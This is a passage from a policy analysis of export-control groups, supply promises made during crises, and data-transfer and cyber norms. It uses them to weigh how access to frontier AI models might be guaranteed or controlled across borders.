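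All these promises concern refusals to export. The MTCR states that members have no right to obtain technology from one another and no duty to supply it. The groups therefore provide useful evidence on whether suppliers can act together, but little guidance on how to keep a supplier from cutting off its customers.

### The end of Condor II

Condor II was an Argentine missile project of the 1980s, with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres. Egypt and Iraq were partners, and Iraq agreed to pay just over three quarters of the cost. More than 150 West European engineers and twenty firms contributed, according to NTI, an American non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction.

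In the winter of 1987–88, less than a year after the MTCR began, it emerged that firms from several member states were still supplying the Condor II project. Other suppliers were in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined. At a meeting in September 1988, members discussed how to restrain the project. The United States also pressed Italy and West Germany to tighten their export controls. Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990. Bowen attributes this outcome largely to the members' embargo and American diplomacy.

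Argentina also had other reasons to stop. NTI reports that Iraq withdrew its money in 1989, after its war with Iran, and that Egypt left the same year. Finishing the missile on its own would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion, while prices were rising 40 per cent a month. The guidance system still had serious faults. In 1988 US prosecutors had charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born engineer, with conspiring to export missile materials for the project. The historian Owen Sirrs thinks this case broke up the supply network, and prosecutors could have brought it without the MTCR.

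The United States also used threats and rewards. In September 1989 President Carlos Menem learned in Washington that Argentina could lose American credit if the project continued. Once Argentina was giving up its missile parts, the United States offered to sponsor it for MTCR membership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993). The two governments also signed an agreement that allowed sales of advanced computers, nuclear technology and guidance systems to Argentina.

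Export controls may themselves have contributed to the loss of Iraqi money. FAS, an association of American scientists, recounts that Iraq ran into delays with its suppliers, cut its order to 17 missiles in 1987 and soon realised it would receive none. But technical problems could also explain some of those delays, and a few may have begun before the MTCR did.

The MTCR probably helped to end Condor II by giving Washington a standard that it could ask its allies to enforce. The standard is unlikely to have been enough without American pressure and Argentina's financial crisis. North Korea, which had little trade with MTCR members to lose, kept selling missiles to Iran and Syria.

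### An exemption for India

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led suppliers to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Under the group's rules, a country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state can buy reactors and fuel only if it accepts "full-scope safeguards", which let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check all its nuclear material (*The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a 2025 briefing from the Vienna research centre VCDNP). India could not meet this condition without opening its weapons programme to inspection.

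In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India at the request of the United States, which wanted closer relations and nuclear trade. Some members were reluctant to reverse the policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. Members must regularly report the transfers to India that they approve to the group.

The rule clearly had some influence before the NSG exempted India from it. The United States spent about three years seeking the exemption rather than ignore a non-binding guideline. One reason was the Hyde Act, a 2006 US law that allowed nuclear trade with India only if the NSG agreed to it. In return for the exemption, India promised to place its civilian reactors under inspection and repeated its commitment not to test nuclear weapons.

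India kept its nuclear weapons and still gained access to nuclear trade that most other countries could get only by giving up the option to have such weapons. Powerful members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have also stretched its rules in other cases. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to an Indian reactor over the objections of nearly every other member, apparently without any serious penalty. China later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had promised them before it joined the group in 2004.

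The rule therefore delayed the United States and gave other countries a chance to bargain, but it did not stop a determined supplier. Much of its force came from Congress, which had made the group's consent a condition in American law. Consensus also lets existing members keep newcomers out. India joined the MTCR in 2016 but is still not listed as a participant in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### How Wassenaar handled intrusion software

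In December 2013 Wassenaar members extended their control list to tools for "intrusion software", after dissidents in several countries had found Western spyware on their devices. They defined intrusion software roughly as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and then takes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, since anyone carrying an infected phone abroad might then have needed a licence.

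"Technology" in these lists includes technical knowledge, which caused trouble for security researchers. Suppose a researcher in Canada finds a flaw in a South Korean phone and emails the manufacturer an explanation of how an attacker could exploit it. That email could have required an export licence. If she had published the same explanation, she would not have needed a licence, because the lists exempt information in the public domain. The rule could discourage researchers from warning manufacturers privately, which gives manufacturers time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it.

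The United States proposed its version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's control on intrusion software in May 2015, but shelved it after receiving more than 260 comments, most of them critical. That year Hewlett-Packard also withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. In December 2017 Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The revised control took effect in the United States only in March 2022.

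The control did give governments some power over spyware companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew the broad export permit of the Milan company Hacking Team, which then needed separate licences for sales outside the EU. But a licensing system also lets a government approve such sales. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but applies similar controls, licensed exports of the Pegasus spyware.

A chemical reactor can also serve good or bad purposes, but an inspector can identify it and look up its specifications. An explanation of a software flaw may be the same whether the reader wants to repair the flaw or exploit it, so Wassenaar members had to base the exemption on the purpose of the exchange. A control on AI models that find such flaws would face the same difficulty. It would also have to change faster than Wassenaar's 2013 text, which took four years to correct, because Anthropic replaced Mythos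 5 within three months.

### Controls agreed outside the groups

Russia belongs to the NSG, the MTCR and Wassenaar, so it can block their decisions. The Swedish research institute SIPRI (2022) found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow MTCR member, had made consensus in that group even harder to reach. In January 2024 the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

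Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the NSG all still took decisions in 2025 that the EU later added to its export-control list, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports. But governments that wanted controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking did not wait for the groups to reach consensus.

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences worldwide for certain quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items. According to its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the rule followed "extensive discussions" with partners, and the relevant multilateral group had not yet adopted the controls. BIS also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which lets American companies export an item without a licence to any country that BIS recognises as having an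 equivalent control on it.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides separately for each item which countries can receive it without a licence. Its table *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, last updated on 2 December 2024, listed Germany as eligible for quantum computers but not for metal 3D printers. A German buyer could therefore receive an American quantum computer without a licence, but a printer required one. BIS would normally approve the licence for the printer, but would normally refuse a licence to send either item to a buyer in China.

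Eight foreign countries qualified for at least one item on the first day, and 14 had qualified by December. This is some evidence that countries wanted the exemption. However, the first eight had adopted their controls before BIS announced it, and the other six may already have been planning theirs. South Korea, a major chipmaker, was not in the December table.

License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) is a one-sided form of mutual recognition, in which the United States accepts other countries' controls as equivalent to its own. The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides which foreign controls qualify, and the exception covers only exports subject to American rules. A partner that wants to exempt its own companies has to do so in its own law. Smaller countries also have less influence under IEC than in a consensus-based group, where each member can block a text. They can either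 copy the American control or go without the exception.

The EU found another way around the deadlock. In May 2025 its member states confirmed commitments to control items on which Wassenaar had not agreed, and the Commission added the items to the EU list as a separate "500 series". The series included quantum computers and chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000, such as Nvidia's H100. National Law Review reports that the member states accepted further commitments in April 2026, and that the extended list took effect on 20 November.

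The new entries cover some less powerful data-centre chips, with a performance from 1,600 up to 6,000, if their performance density is at least 5.92. Exporters calculate the density by dividing the chip's performance by the area of its most advanced silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a performance of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7 and needs a licence. If its area were 800 square millimetres, its density would be 5, below the limit.

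Britain and the United States now also give easier terms to some countries outside the groups. In June 2026, Britain extended an open licence for dual-use goods to countries including Singapore, Chile and Uruguay after its review of past exports found little risk, according to National Law Review's *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026). The United States gave favoured status to the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to none of the four groups. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that Washington will vet individual recipients there instead of trusting the whole country.

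### Model weights and remote access

The published summaries of the EU's 2026 list mention chips and chipmaking equipment, but not model weights or remote use of computing power. That list includes the groups' latest decisions, so probably none of them had agreed to control either by 2025. Members may have discussed both, but Wassenaar keeps its exchanges confidential. The US control on closed model weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed in November 2026, was a national measure. So is a January 2026 rule that requires some chip exporters to list remote users from China and seven other places (BIS, 2026).

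Before the Nuclear Suppliers Group adds a dual-use item to its list, members consider whether countries seeking weapons have tried to obtain it, whether controlling it is possible and useful, and how many suppliers there are. The weights of a closed frontier model might meet these criteria while only a few companies hold them, but a control would achieve little once someone had stolen or published them. The Wassenaar Arrangement's exemption for software in the public domain would probably cover open-weight models anyway.

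Remote access to AI models fits the groups' control lists less well. The groups control transfers of goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents a model receives only its answers. Members would first have to agree that providing the service counts as a transfer, or write a separate rule for services. They would then need a version of the no-undercut policy. If one government refused a customer access to a model, another would have to consult it before granting access to a similar model, so members would have to define how similar the models must be. The Australia Group can compare the specifications of two reactors, but two models with equal test scores may differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker.

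### Are the groups cartels?

States outside the groups have long objected that rich suppliers meet in private to decide what everyone else may buy. China and the Soviet Union saw the MTCR as discriminating against their economic and security interests. Bowen agrees that its founders intended it to discriminate, and adds that they wanted common rules partly to stop any member from gaining a commercial advantage over the others. Developing countries particularly object that missile controls can also hold back civilian space programmes, because rockets that launch satellites use almost the same technology as missiles.

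The Nuclear Suppliers Group denies that its guidelines discriminate. It points out that most members are also major importers and have to give suppliers the same assurances as outsiders do. The group has no mechanism for limiting supply and does not decide on licences collectively. It maintains that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes that inspectors could not check.

Voluntary export-control groups have a good answer to the narrow charge that they are cartels. Companies in a cartel restrict sales to raise prices, while exporters in these groups lose money on each refusal. The groups have a weaker answer to the complaint that they treat countries unequally. Their no-undercut policy does stop some suppliers from competing for a customer whom another has refused, and outsiders cannot check the groups' claims about refusals because members share refusal notices in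 confidence. India's exemption also shows that a powerful sponsor can obtain terms that other countries cannot.

Membership has sometimes brought commercial benefits. In 1993 the United States began to consider selling space-launch technology to members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) for peaceful programmes, while still opposing such programmes elsewhere. This encouraged countries such as Brazil to accept the rules, but gave those left outside a reason to call the MTCR a club. A group of AI suppliers that offered its best models only to members would invite the same complaint, especially if refused customers could not learn why or appeal.

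## Have promises to keep supplies flowing held in a crisis?

Members of export-control groups agree on what they will refuse to sell. Governments have also made promises on trade, food and medicine to keep selling when supplies are short. They broke the broadest of these promises within a year. A narrow exemption for food aid has probably done better, though governments took eleven years to make it a World Trade Organization (WTO) decision. Donors paid for a nuclear fuel stockpile in Kazakhstan instead of relying on suppliers' promises alone.

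### The G20 pledge of 2008

Leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, met in Washington in November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. In the *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), they pledged not to raise new barriers to trade or investment or impose new export restrictions for 12 months. The text contained no exception for emergencies and no penalty for breaking the pledge. Later summits extended the pledge, at one point to the end of 2013, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

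Global Trade Alert, an independent monitoring project, counts government measures that favour domestic firms over foreign ones. According to VoxEU (2013), by August 2013 the project had found 1,527 such measures by G20 members since the pledge, and almost 89 per cent were still in force. Many measures come to light late, which makes recent years look better than they were. To compare years fairly, the project counted only the measures it had found by 19 August of the following year. That count rose 23 per cent, from 273 for 2009 to 335 for 2012.

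The project also compared G20 members with the ten next-largest trading nations, which had made no such pledge. The G20 did worse on five of six measures, including how much of its new protectionism it later withdrew. This suggests that the pledge did little to restrain its members, though it does not prove that the pledge did harm, since the two groups differ in other ways.

The WTO took a milder view. It recorded 1,244 restrictive measures by G20 members since 2008, only 282 of which had been removed, but still called the response to the crisis "significantly more muted than originally expected", according to tralac, a South African trade-law centre. The WTO and Global Trade Alert disagreed partly because they counted different things. In June 2010 the WTO estimated that import restrictions since the previous November affected about 0.4 per cent of world imports. Global Trade Alert totalled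 the trade covered by 22 very large measures and got more than 10 per cent, according to VoxEU. Most of the 22 were not tariff increases, and WTO rules covered them weakly or not at all. Global Trade Alert conceded that some may not have reduced trade.

Governments rarely raised tariffs in the pledge's first year, but they helped their own firms in less visible ways, such as bailouts. WTO law already limited many tariffs, so it may explain the restraint on tariffs better than the pledge does.

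Most of these measures protected domestic firms and did not cut off foreign buyers, so they are only indirect evidence about promises to supply. In 2018 the G20 leaders' joint statement left out the pledge to fight protectionism for the first time, according to Reuters. More recent figures on exports are worse. By mid-2026, export restrictions and similar measures introduced since 2009 covered 9.1 per cent of G20 exports, up from 5.4 per cent six months earlier, according to the WTO's *Trade-facilitating measures help offset rise in new G20 trade restrictions* (2026).

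The official monitors do not accuse anyone of breaking a promise. In their *Reports on G20 Trade and Investment Measures* (2025), the WTO and two other organisations say that listing a measure "implies no judgement" about whether it is protectionist. The Basel Committee, by contrast, publishes a grade for each country.

### An exemption for food aid

Food exporters often ban sales abroad when prices rise, which pushes prices up further for everyone else. In the G20's *Action Plan on Food Price Volatility and Agriculture* (2011), ministers agreed to exempt food that the World Food Programme (WFP), a United Nations agency, buys for non-commercial humanitarian purposes, but they did not promise to stop imposing bans. They also wanted the WTO to consider a resolution on the subject that December.

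Nine years later the exemption was apparently not working reliably. WFP staff told a WTO meeting in November 2020 that they had struggled to buy food after several countries restricted exports during the pandemic, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. Soon afterwards 53 WTO members promised not to restrict the agency's purchases. India, which had accepted the same exemption as a G20 member in 2011, still opposed a blanket exemption in June 2022 because it wanted freedom to protect its own food supply (Business Standard).

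WTO members adopted the exemption that month. IICA's *Ministerial decision on world food programme food purchases exemption from export prohibitions* records their added statement that the exemption does not prevent a government from taking measures to secure its own food supply in line with WTO agreements. A government could try to rely on this statement to stop a sale.

The decision came during a food crisis. In 2022, 32 countries imposed 77 export restrictions, and compliance with the duty to notify the WTO was weak, according to IFPRI, a food-policy research institute. The World Food Programme (WFP) nevertheless bought 160,414 tonnes of food from India that year, making India one of its ten largest sources, according to its *Update on food procurement* (2023). India had banned exports of broken rice in September. The annual figure does not show how much WFP bought after the ban, so it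 is only weak evidence that the exemption worked.

Australia, Canada, Brazil, Switzerland and Britain later asked India at the WTO whether it had kept its exporters out of WFP tenders for broken rice for Cameroon, Togo and Algeria. India took note of the question and promised an answer, according to Rice News Today. India Seatrade News reported instead that the UN had barred Indian exporters because of India's restrictions. Either way, the exemption may have failed in these cases, but it was precise enough for other governments to ask India a yes-or-no question. Ministers at the same conference also adopted a broader declaration on emergency food measures. Under it, governments should notify these measures to the WTO and follow its rules, which others can check. But the measures should also be temporary, targeted and transparent, and minimise trade distortions "as far as possible", which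 is much more open to argument.

Most food imports fall outside the exemption because they are ordinary commercial purchases. According to IISD's *World Trade Organization Agriculture Negotiations at MC13*, export restrictions affected 29.6 per cent of the calories that the least developed countries imported during the 2008 crisis, 18.2 per cent during the pandemic and 26.3 per cent in the first months of the war in Ukraine. Some countries obtained individual exceptions. In December 2023, India exempted Kenya, Egypt and three others from its ban on white rice. Such exceptions help, but the exporter chooses who gets them, just as Washington chose its "trusted partners" for Mythos 5.

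### Vaccines in 2021

When the pandemic began, over 90 per cent of governments' new trade restrictions were export bans on medical products such as masks, gloves and medicines, according to GhanaWeb. COVAX, a scheme run by the World Health Organization and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, was meant to prevent a similar scramble for vaccines. Countries bought vaccines together, and donors paid for the poorest. COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but delivered its billionth only in mid-January 2022.

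COVAX depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. By late March 2021 it had received 28 million doses from the institute and expected up to 90 million more by the end of April. But infections in India were rising steeply, and the government held back exports to vaccinate its own population. COVAX's contract with the institute did not prevent this, and deliveries resumed only in late November.

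The European Union also introduced export controls in January 2021, after its own vaccine deliveries fell short. In March, Italy used them to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The EU approved almost all other export requests and had exported more than a billion doses by October, mostly to countries that had bought them. A government with export controls can therefore still let most supplies through, but buyers have to trust it to do so.

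Rich countries also promised donations. In June 2021 the G7 pledged to share at least 870 million doses within a year and aimed to deliver half by December. The People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group, reported in October that rich countries had delivered 261 million of the 1.8 billion doses they had promised, or about 14 per cent. Some of those promises ran into 2022, so some of the undelivered doses were not yet due.

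The delay still mattered, because a vaccine is most useful before a wave of infections. Donors gave more once they had doses to spare, and some of those doses arrived close to their expiry dates. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly because they were about to expire.

### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, which only a few countries produce in large amounts. A country that fears its supply will be cut off for political reasons may want to enrich uranium itself, but the same technology can produce material for bombs. To reduce this fear, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided in December 2010 to create a reserve of low-enriched uranium. Donors, including the United States, the EU, Kuwait and the non-profit NTI, gave $150 million to set it up and run it for at least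 ten years.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to power a large city for three years, according to the IAEA. Kazakhstan hosts the uranium, but the IAEA owns it.

A country can request fuel from the IAEA's uranium bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot buy uranium elsewhere. It must also accept IAEA inspections of its nuclear material and have no unresolved inspection issue before the agency's board. The IAEA's director general decides whether the request meets these conditions, so the supplier that cut the country off has no veto. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor.

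The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, and no country had asked it for fuel by the time of that article. This may mean that the market worked well or that few countries met the bank's conditions. How the bank would perform in a real crisis is therefore unknown.

Even this reserve depends on other countries. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA made transit agreements with Russia and China. Another plant also has to make the uranium into fuel for a particular type of reactor. If only the original supplier could make that fuel, the reserve would not help much.

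Other fuel guarantees leave the supplier with more control. According to the IAEA, Russia keeps a uranium reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, and Britain has guaranteed enrichment services. In a crisis, Russia would have to let the uranium leave the country, and Britain would have to let its industry provide the enrichment.

### Why a reserve is easier to rely on

A promise to supply works only if suppliers keep it in an emergency, when they are most tempted to break it, as in the restraint game described earlier. With a reserve, suppliers hand over the goods in calm times, when they have plenty, and cannot easily take them back later if someone else owns and stores them.

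How much the supplier gives up also matters. WFP bought about 3 million tonnes of cereals in 2022, less than 1 per cent of world trade, so an exporter gives up very little by exempting the agency. If India had kept up vaccine exports in spring 2021, Indians would have had fewer doses during a deadly wave of infections. The 2008 pledge required a different sacrifice, since governments had to refrain from helping voters' employers in a recession.

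The food exemption had only limited success. WFP still had trouble in 2020, and the rice dispute casts doubt on India's later conduct. But a narrow promise is easier to keep and to check than a broad one, though it protects fewer people.

### Could anyone stockpile AI?

A country can store grain for months, but a hospital cannot store next month's answers from a hosted AI model, because the model produces each answer only when a user sends a question. The hospital could pay for a year of use in advance, but this would give it only a claim against the developer, much like the one COVAX had under its contract with the Serum Institute.

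The nearest equivalent to the fuel bank would be a copy of the model's weights in a data centre outside the supplier state's control. A neutral body would need enough chips and skilled staff to run the model, and the developer's permission to start when agreed conditions were met. Companies already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, in which a third party keeps a program's source code in case the seller goes out of business.

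The neutral body should probably run the model itself and send users only the answers, because anyone who received the weights could copy them without limit, whereas a reactor uses up its uranium. Even then, a single theft from the data centre could spread the model permanently. The body would also have to ration computing power. If it could answer a million questions a day, and hospitals needed 600,000 while banks needed 5 million, it could meet all of the hospitals' demand but only a small part of the banks'.

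Stored models also become outdated faster than stored uranium. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within three months, so a reserve would need regular deposits of new models, which the developer or its government could stop at any time. Users would still have the older model if that happened, so they would not suddenly lose service, but they could fall behind.

Suppliers accepted the fuel bank partly because nobody can make a bomb from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further. But attackers could use a model like Mythos 5 as it is. The US government would be more likely to allow a reserve of an older or less dangerous model, which might be enough for hospital paperwork but not for cyber defence.

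For ordinary work, an open-weight model that users have already downloaded is a cheaper backup. It may perform worse than the hosted model, and a hospital, for example, would have to install and test it before a cut-off. The hospital would also need its own chips, or a data centre that would still serve it in a crisis.

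## How have voluntary norms fared for data transfers and cyber operations?

Questions to a hosted AI model and its answers cross borders as data, unlike grain or uranium, which must be physically transported. Governments have had voluntary standards for personal data since 1980. These have served well as templates for national laws, but they failed when a company's promise to its customers conflicted with its own government's demand for their data. Norms on hacking have a weaker record. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal each other's trade secrets. That promise, helped by a threat of sanctions, may have restrained China for about two years.

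### The OECD guidelines of 1980

In the 1970s several European countries passed privacy laws, some of which restricted sending personal data abroad. American computer companies feared losing business. In September 1980 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on non-binding guidelines that served both sides. Under the guidelines, organisations should limit the personal data they collect, state what they want it for, keep it secure, and let people see and correct their own records. In return, each member should let data flow freely to any other member that substantially followed these principles.

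Some governments later used the guidelines to write their laws. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites them in its preamble, and New Zealand passed its 1993 act to protect privacy "in general accordance with" them. In Canada, businesses, consumer groups and officials first turned the guidelines' principles into a voluntary code, which they published in 1996, and Parliament attached that code to a binding law four years later.

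The guidelines explain less of the privacy law in Europe. Sweden, West Germany and France had privacy laws before 1980, and the Council of Europe opened a binding privacy treaty for signature in 1981. The United States also accepted the guidelines, but it still has no general federal privacy law for companies. The guidelines seem to have helped governments that already wanted to legislate, but not to have persuaded any that were reluctant.

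### How a company gets a privacy certificate

Privacy laws still differed in detail, so a company that moved data between several countries had to comply with each country's law. In 2011 the members of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, created the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), which let companies show that they meet a common standard.

A company applies to an "accountability agent", a certifier that the participating governments have approved. The agent checks the company's practices against 50 requirements. If the company later breaks them, the agent can take action or report the company to a public authority. Joining is voluntary, but the promises that come with the certificate are enforceable. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces them and can treat a false privacy claim as deception. In 2017 it settled with three companies that had claimed to take part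 in the scheme but had no certificate.

Private agents earn fees from the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. TRUSTe, the scheme's first agent, settled a case with the same commission in 2014. The commission had accused it of skipping more than 1,000 annual checks on companies that displayed its other privacy seals. TRUSTe is now called TrustArc and still certifies companies.

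In 2022 seven of the nine participating economies set up the Global CBPR Forum, which opened the scheme to countries outside APEC. In *Global CBPRs*, the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf saw few differences from the old rules. The forum has since written stricter rules, which apply from April 2027. They raise the number of requirements to 57, including some on children's data and breach notification.

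The scheme has ten full members, according to TrustArc (2026): Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial laws. Britain, Bermuda, Mauritius and Nigeria are associates. About 100 companies held certificates when the global version opened in June 2025, and the number grew by 30 per cent in nine months, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report April 2025-2026* (2026), which implies about 130. The forum also mentions more than 2,000 "entities", but the International Trade Administration, a US agency, says this figure includes subsidiaries covered by a parent company's certificate.

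### Why few companies applied

The Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) scheme grew slowly from the start. The Internet Society (2015) described a "chicken and egg" problem, in which companies and governments each waited for the other to join. Only the United States had an agent at the time, so only companies there could apply. After a decade the scheme had certified 48 companies, 39 of them American, according to MLex's *CBPR regains its mojo as South Korean tech companies consider its benefits*.

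Latch (2023) surveyed companies for *Industry Perspective*, a paper for APEC's business council, to find out why few had sought APEC's privacy certification. Three quarters of those surveyed had no difficulty moving personal data across borders. Most used contracts, which they could sign quickly whenever they needed to transfer data, whereas certification could take a large company six months. Small companies preferred their own country's privacy mark because APEC certification did not exempt them from domestic law. One company that had considered applying found that almost none of its clients cared about certification.

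Companies also told Latch that regulation was usually the deciding factor, and gave the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an example. A company that offers goods or services to people in the EU must obey the GDPR whether or not it has a CBPR certificate. If its budget for privacy lawyers is limited, it will spend the money on complying with the GDPR, because violations can lead to a fine.

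The certificate is more useful where a government accepts it in place of another legal requirement. Japanese law generally requires a company to get a customer's consent before sending their data abroad, but not if the recipient holds a certificate. Singapore, Bermuda and the Dubai centre also recognise certificates as a legal basis for transfers.

Even in Japan, the certificate does not work for data from Europe. When the European Commission approved transfers to Japan in 2019, it ruled out relying on a CBPR certificate to send the data on to a third country, because it considered the protection clearly lower than under Japanese law. A Tokyo retailer can therefore send its Japanese customers' records to a certified company in California, but it needs consent or a suitable contract to send its European customers' records to the same company. The 2027 requirements may well be more closely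 aligned with the GDPR, as BBB National Programs (2026), an American certifier, says, but EU authorities would still have to accept the certificate before anyone could use it for European data.

### Two agreements that the EU's court struck down

The United States and the EU attracted many more companies to a voluntary scheme. Since 1995, EU law has generally allowed companies to send personal data only to countries with adequate protection, unless they use safeguards such as approved contracts. In 2000 the Commission accepted a scheme called Safe Harbor. An American company could declare each year that it followed a set of privacy principles, and European companies could then send it data as if it were in a country with adequate protection. More than 4,000 companies joined. Safe Harbor was voluntary, like CBPR, but joining it gave companies a way to satisfy the EU's legal restriction on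 data transfers.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency collected data from American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook's European subsidiary was sending his data to the United States. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which invalidated the Commission's Safe Harbor decision in October 2015.

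The court's reasoning applied whether or not Facebook had kept its promises. The principles bound only the companies that had signed up, and even they had to set the principles aside whenever American national security law required it. Europeans also had no way to challenge the surveillance in an American court. The EU's binding Charter of Fundamental Rights gives them rights to privacy and to an effective legal remedy, neither of which a company could guarantee against its own government.

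The two sides replaced Safe Harbor in 2016 with the Privacy Shield, which added written assurances from US officials and an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. By 2020 more than 5,000 companies had joined. In July of that year the court struck down the Privacy Shield too, in another case that Schrems had started. The court found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson could not give binding orders to the intelligence services.

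Many companies switched to approved contracts, which the court had upheld, but these contracts do not bind intelligence agencies either. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers it made under such contracts.

In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order limiting surveillance and had a special court set up to review complaints from Europeans. The European Commission relied on these changes when it approved a third scheme for data transfers to the United States, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, so the framework still depends partly on American goodwill.

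The EU got more from the United States through these cases than most recipients of a service could expect. American companies wanted European data, and the court could stop them from receiving it, so the US government had a commercial reason to restrain its agencies. The pressure came from binding law, and the voluntary schemes gave companies a practical way to comply.

### What governments promised about access to data

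In December 2022, after the second judgment, all 38 OECD members and the EU also adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. Under its seven principles, governments should have a legal basis and a legitimate aim for obtaining the data, get approval beforehand, handle the data safely, be open about the rules, and provide for independent oversight and redress.

This declaration addresses the weakness that the court found in Safe Harbor, because it covers what governments do and not only what companies do. But it is not binding, and its members presented the principles as a description of their existing laws and practices, which makes it shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth. It may help regulators distinguish countries that place legal limits on surveillance from those that do not, but it would not have changed either judgment. The court compared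 American law with European rights, and a political statement could not have supplied the missing remedy.

An AI access norm could divide in the same way. Certificates could show that a data centre in Malaysia checks its customers, and they would attract applicants if the United States accepted them in place of a licence. But only a promise by the US government could protect the Jakarta bank against an order like the one in June 2026, and that promise would add little if it only described what the government already does.

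### Eleven norms for conduct in cyberspace

Lawyers could examine American surveillance because much of it rested on published laws. But governments that break into foreign computers usually deny it, which makes promises of restraint harder to check.

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. The General Assembly called on all states that December to be guided by them. In shortened form, states should:

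1. cooperate to make the use of information technology more stable and secure;
2. consider all relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident;
3. not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online;
4. exchange information and help to prosecute criminal and terrorist use;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy;
6. not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of international law;
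7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. respond to requests for help from states under attack;
9. protect the supply chain and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools;
10. encourage people to report software flaws responsibly;
11. not attack other states' computer emergency teams, or use their own to attack others.

The third, sixth and eleventh norms are prohibitions, and the sixth soon failed to prevent an attack. In the same month as the General Assembly's resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with this attack and with releasing NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and, by a White House estimate, caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide. Russia denied responsibility. The officers are unlikely to stand trial unless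 they travel to a country that would hand them over.

The wording of the sixth norm also leaves room for argument. It covers only activity that violates international law and intentionally damages infrastructure or impairs its use. In February 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied this. Even if the report is accurate, China could argue that it has complied as long as the hackers do not disrupt anything.

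States have sometimes followed the norms on cooperation. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from American companies, after a request from Washington. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation soon stopped.

All UN members endorsed the cyber norms again in 2021, and in July 2025 they agreed to create a permanent forum on the subject. It is easy for states to keep supporting the norms, because there are no inspections and nobody officially decides whether a state has broken them. The norms give victims agreed language for a complaint, which other governments can repeat. There is little evidence that the norms have stopped an attack that a powerful state wanted to carry out.

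### What the United States and China promised in 2015

A promise between two governments about one kind of hacking is a better test because their conduct before and after is easier to compare. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property for their companies' advantage, or knowingly help others do so. The G20 leaders adopted a similar position that November.

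The agreement did not restrict ordinary espionage. Earlier in 2015, the US government's personnel office had disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 22 million people, and American officials suspected China. Stealing such records for intelligence purposes would not have broken the agreement, so each government could accept it without giving up spying on the other.

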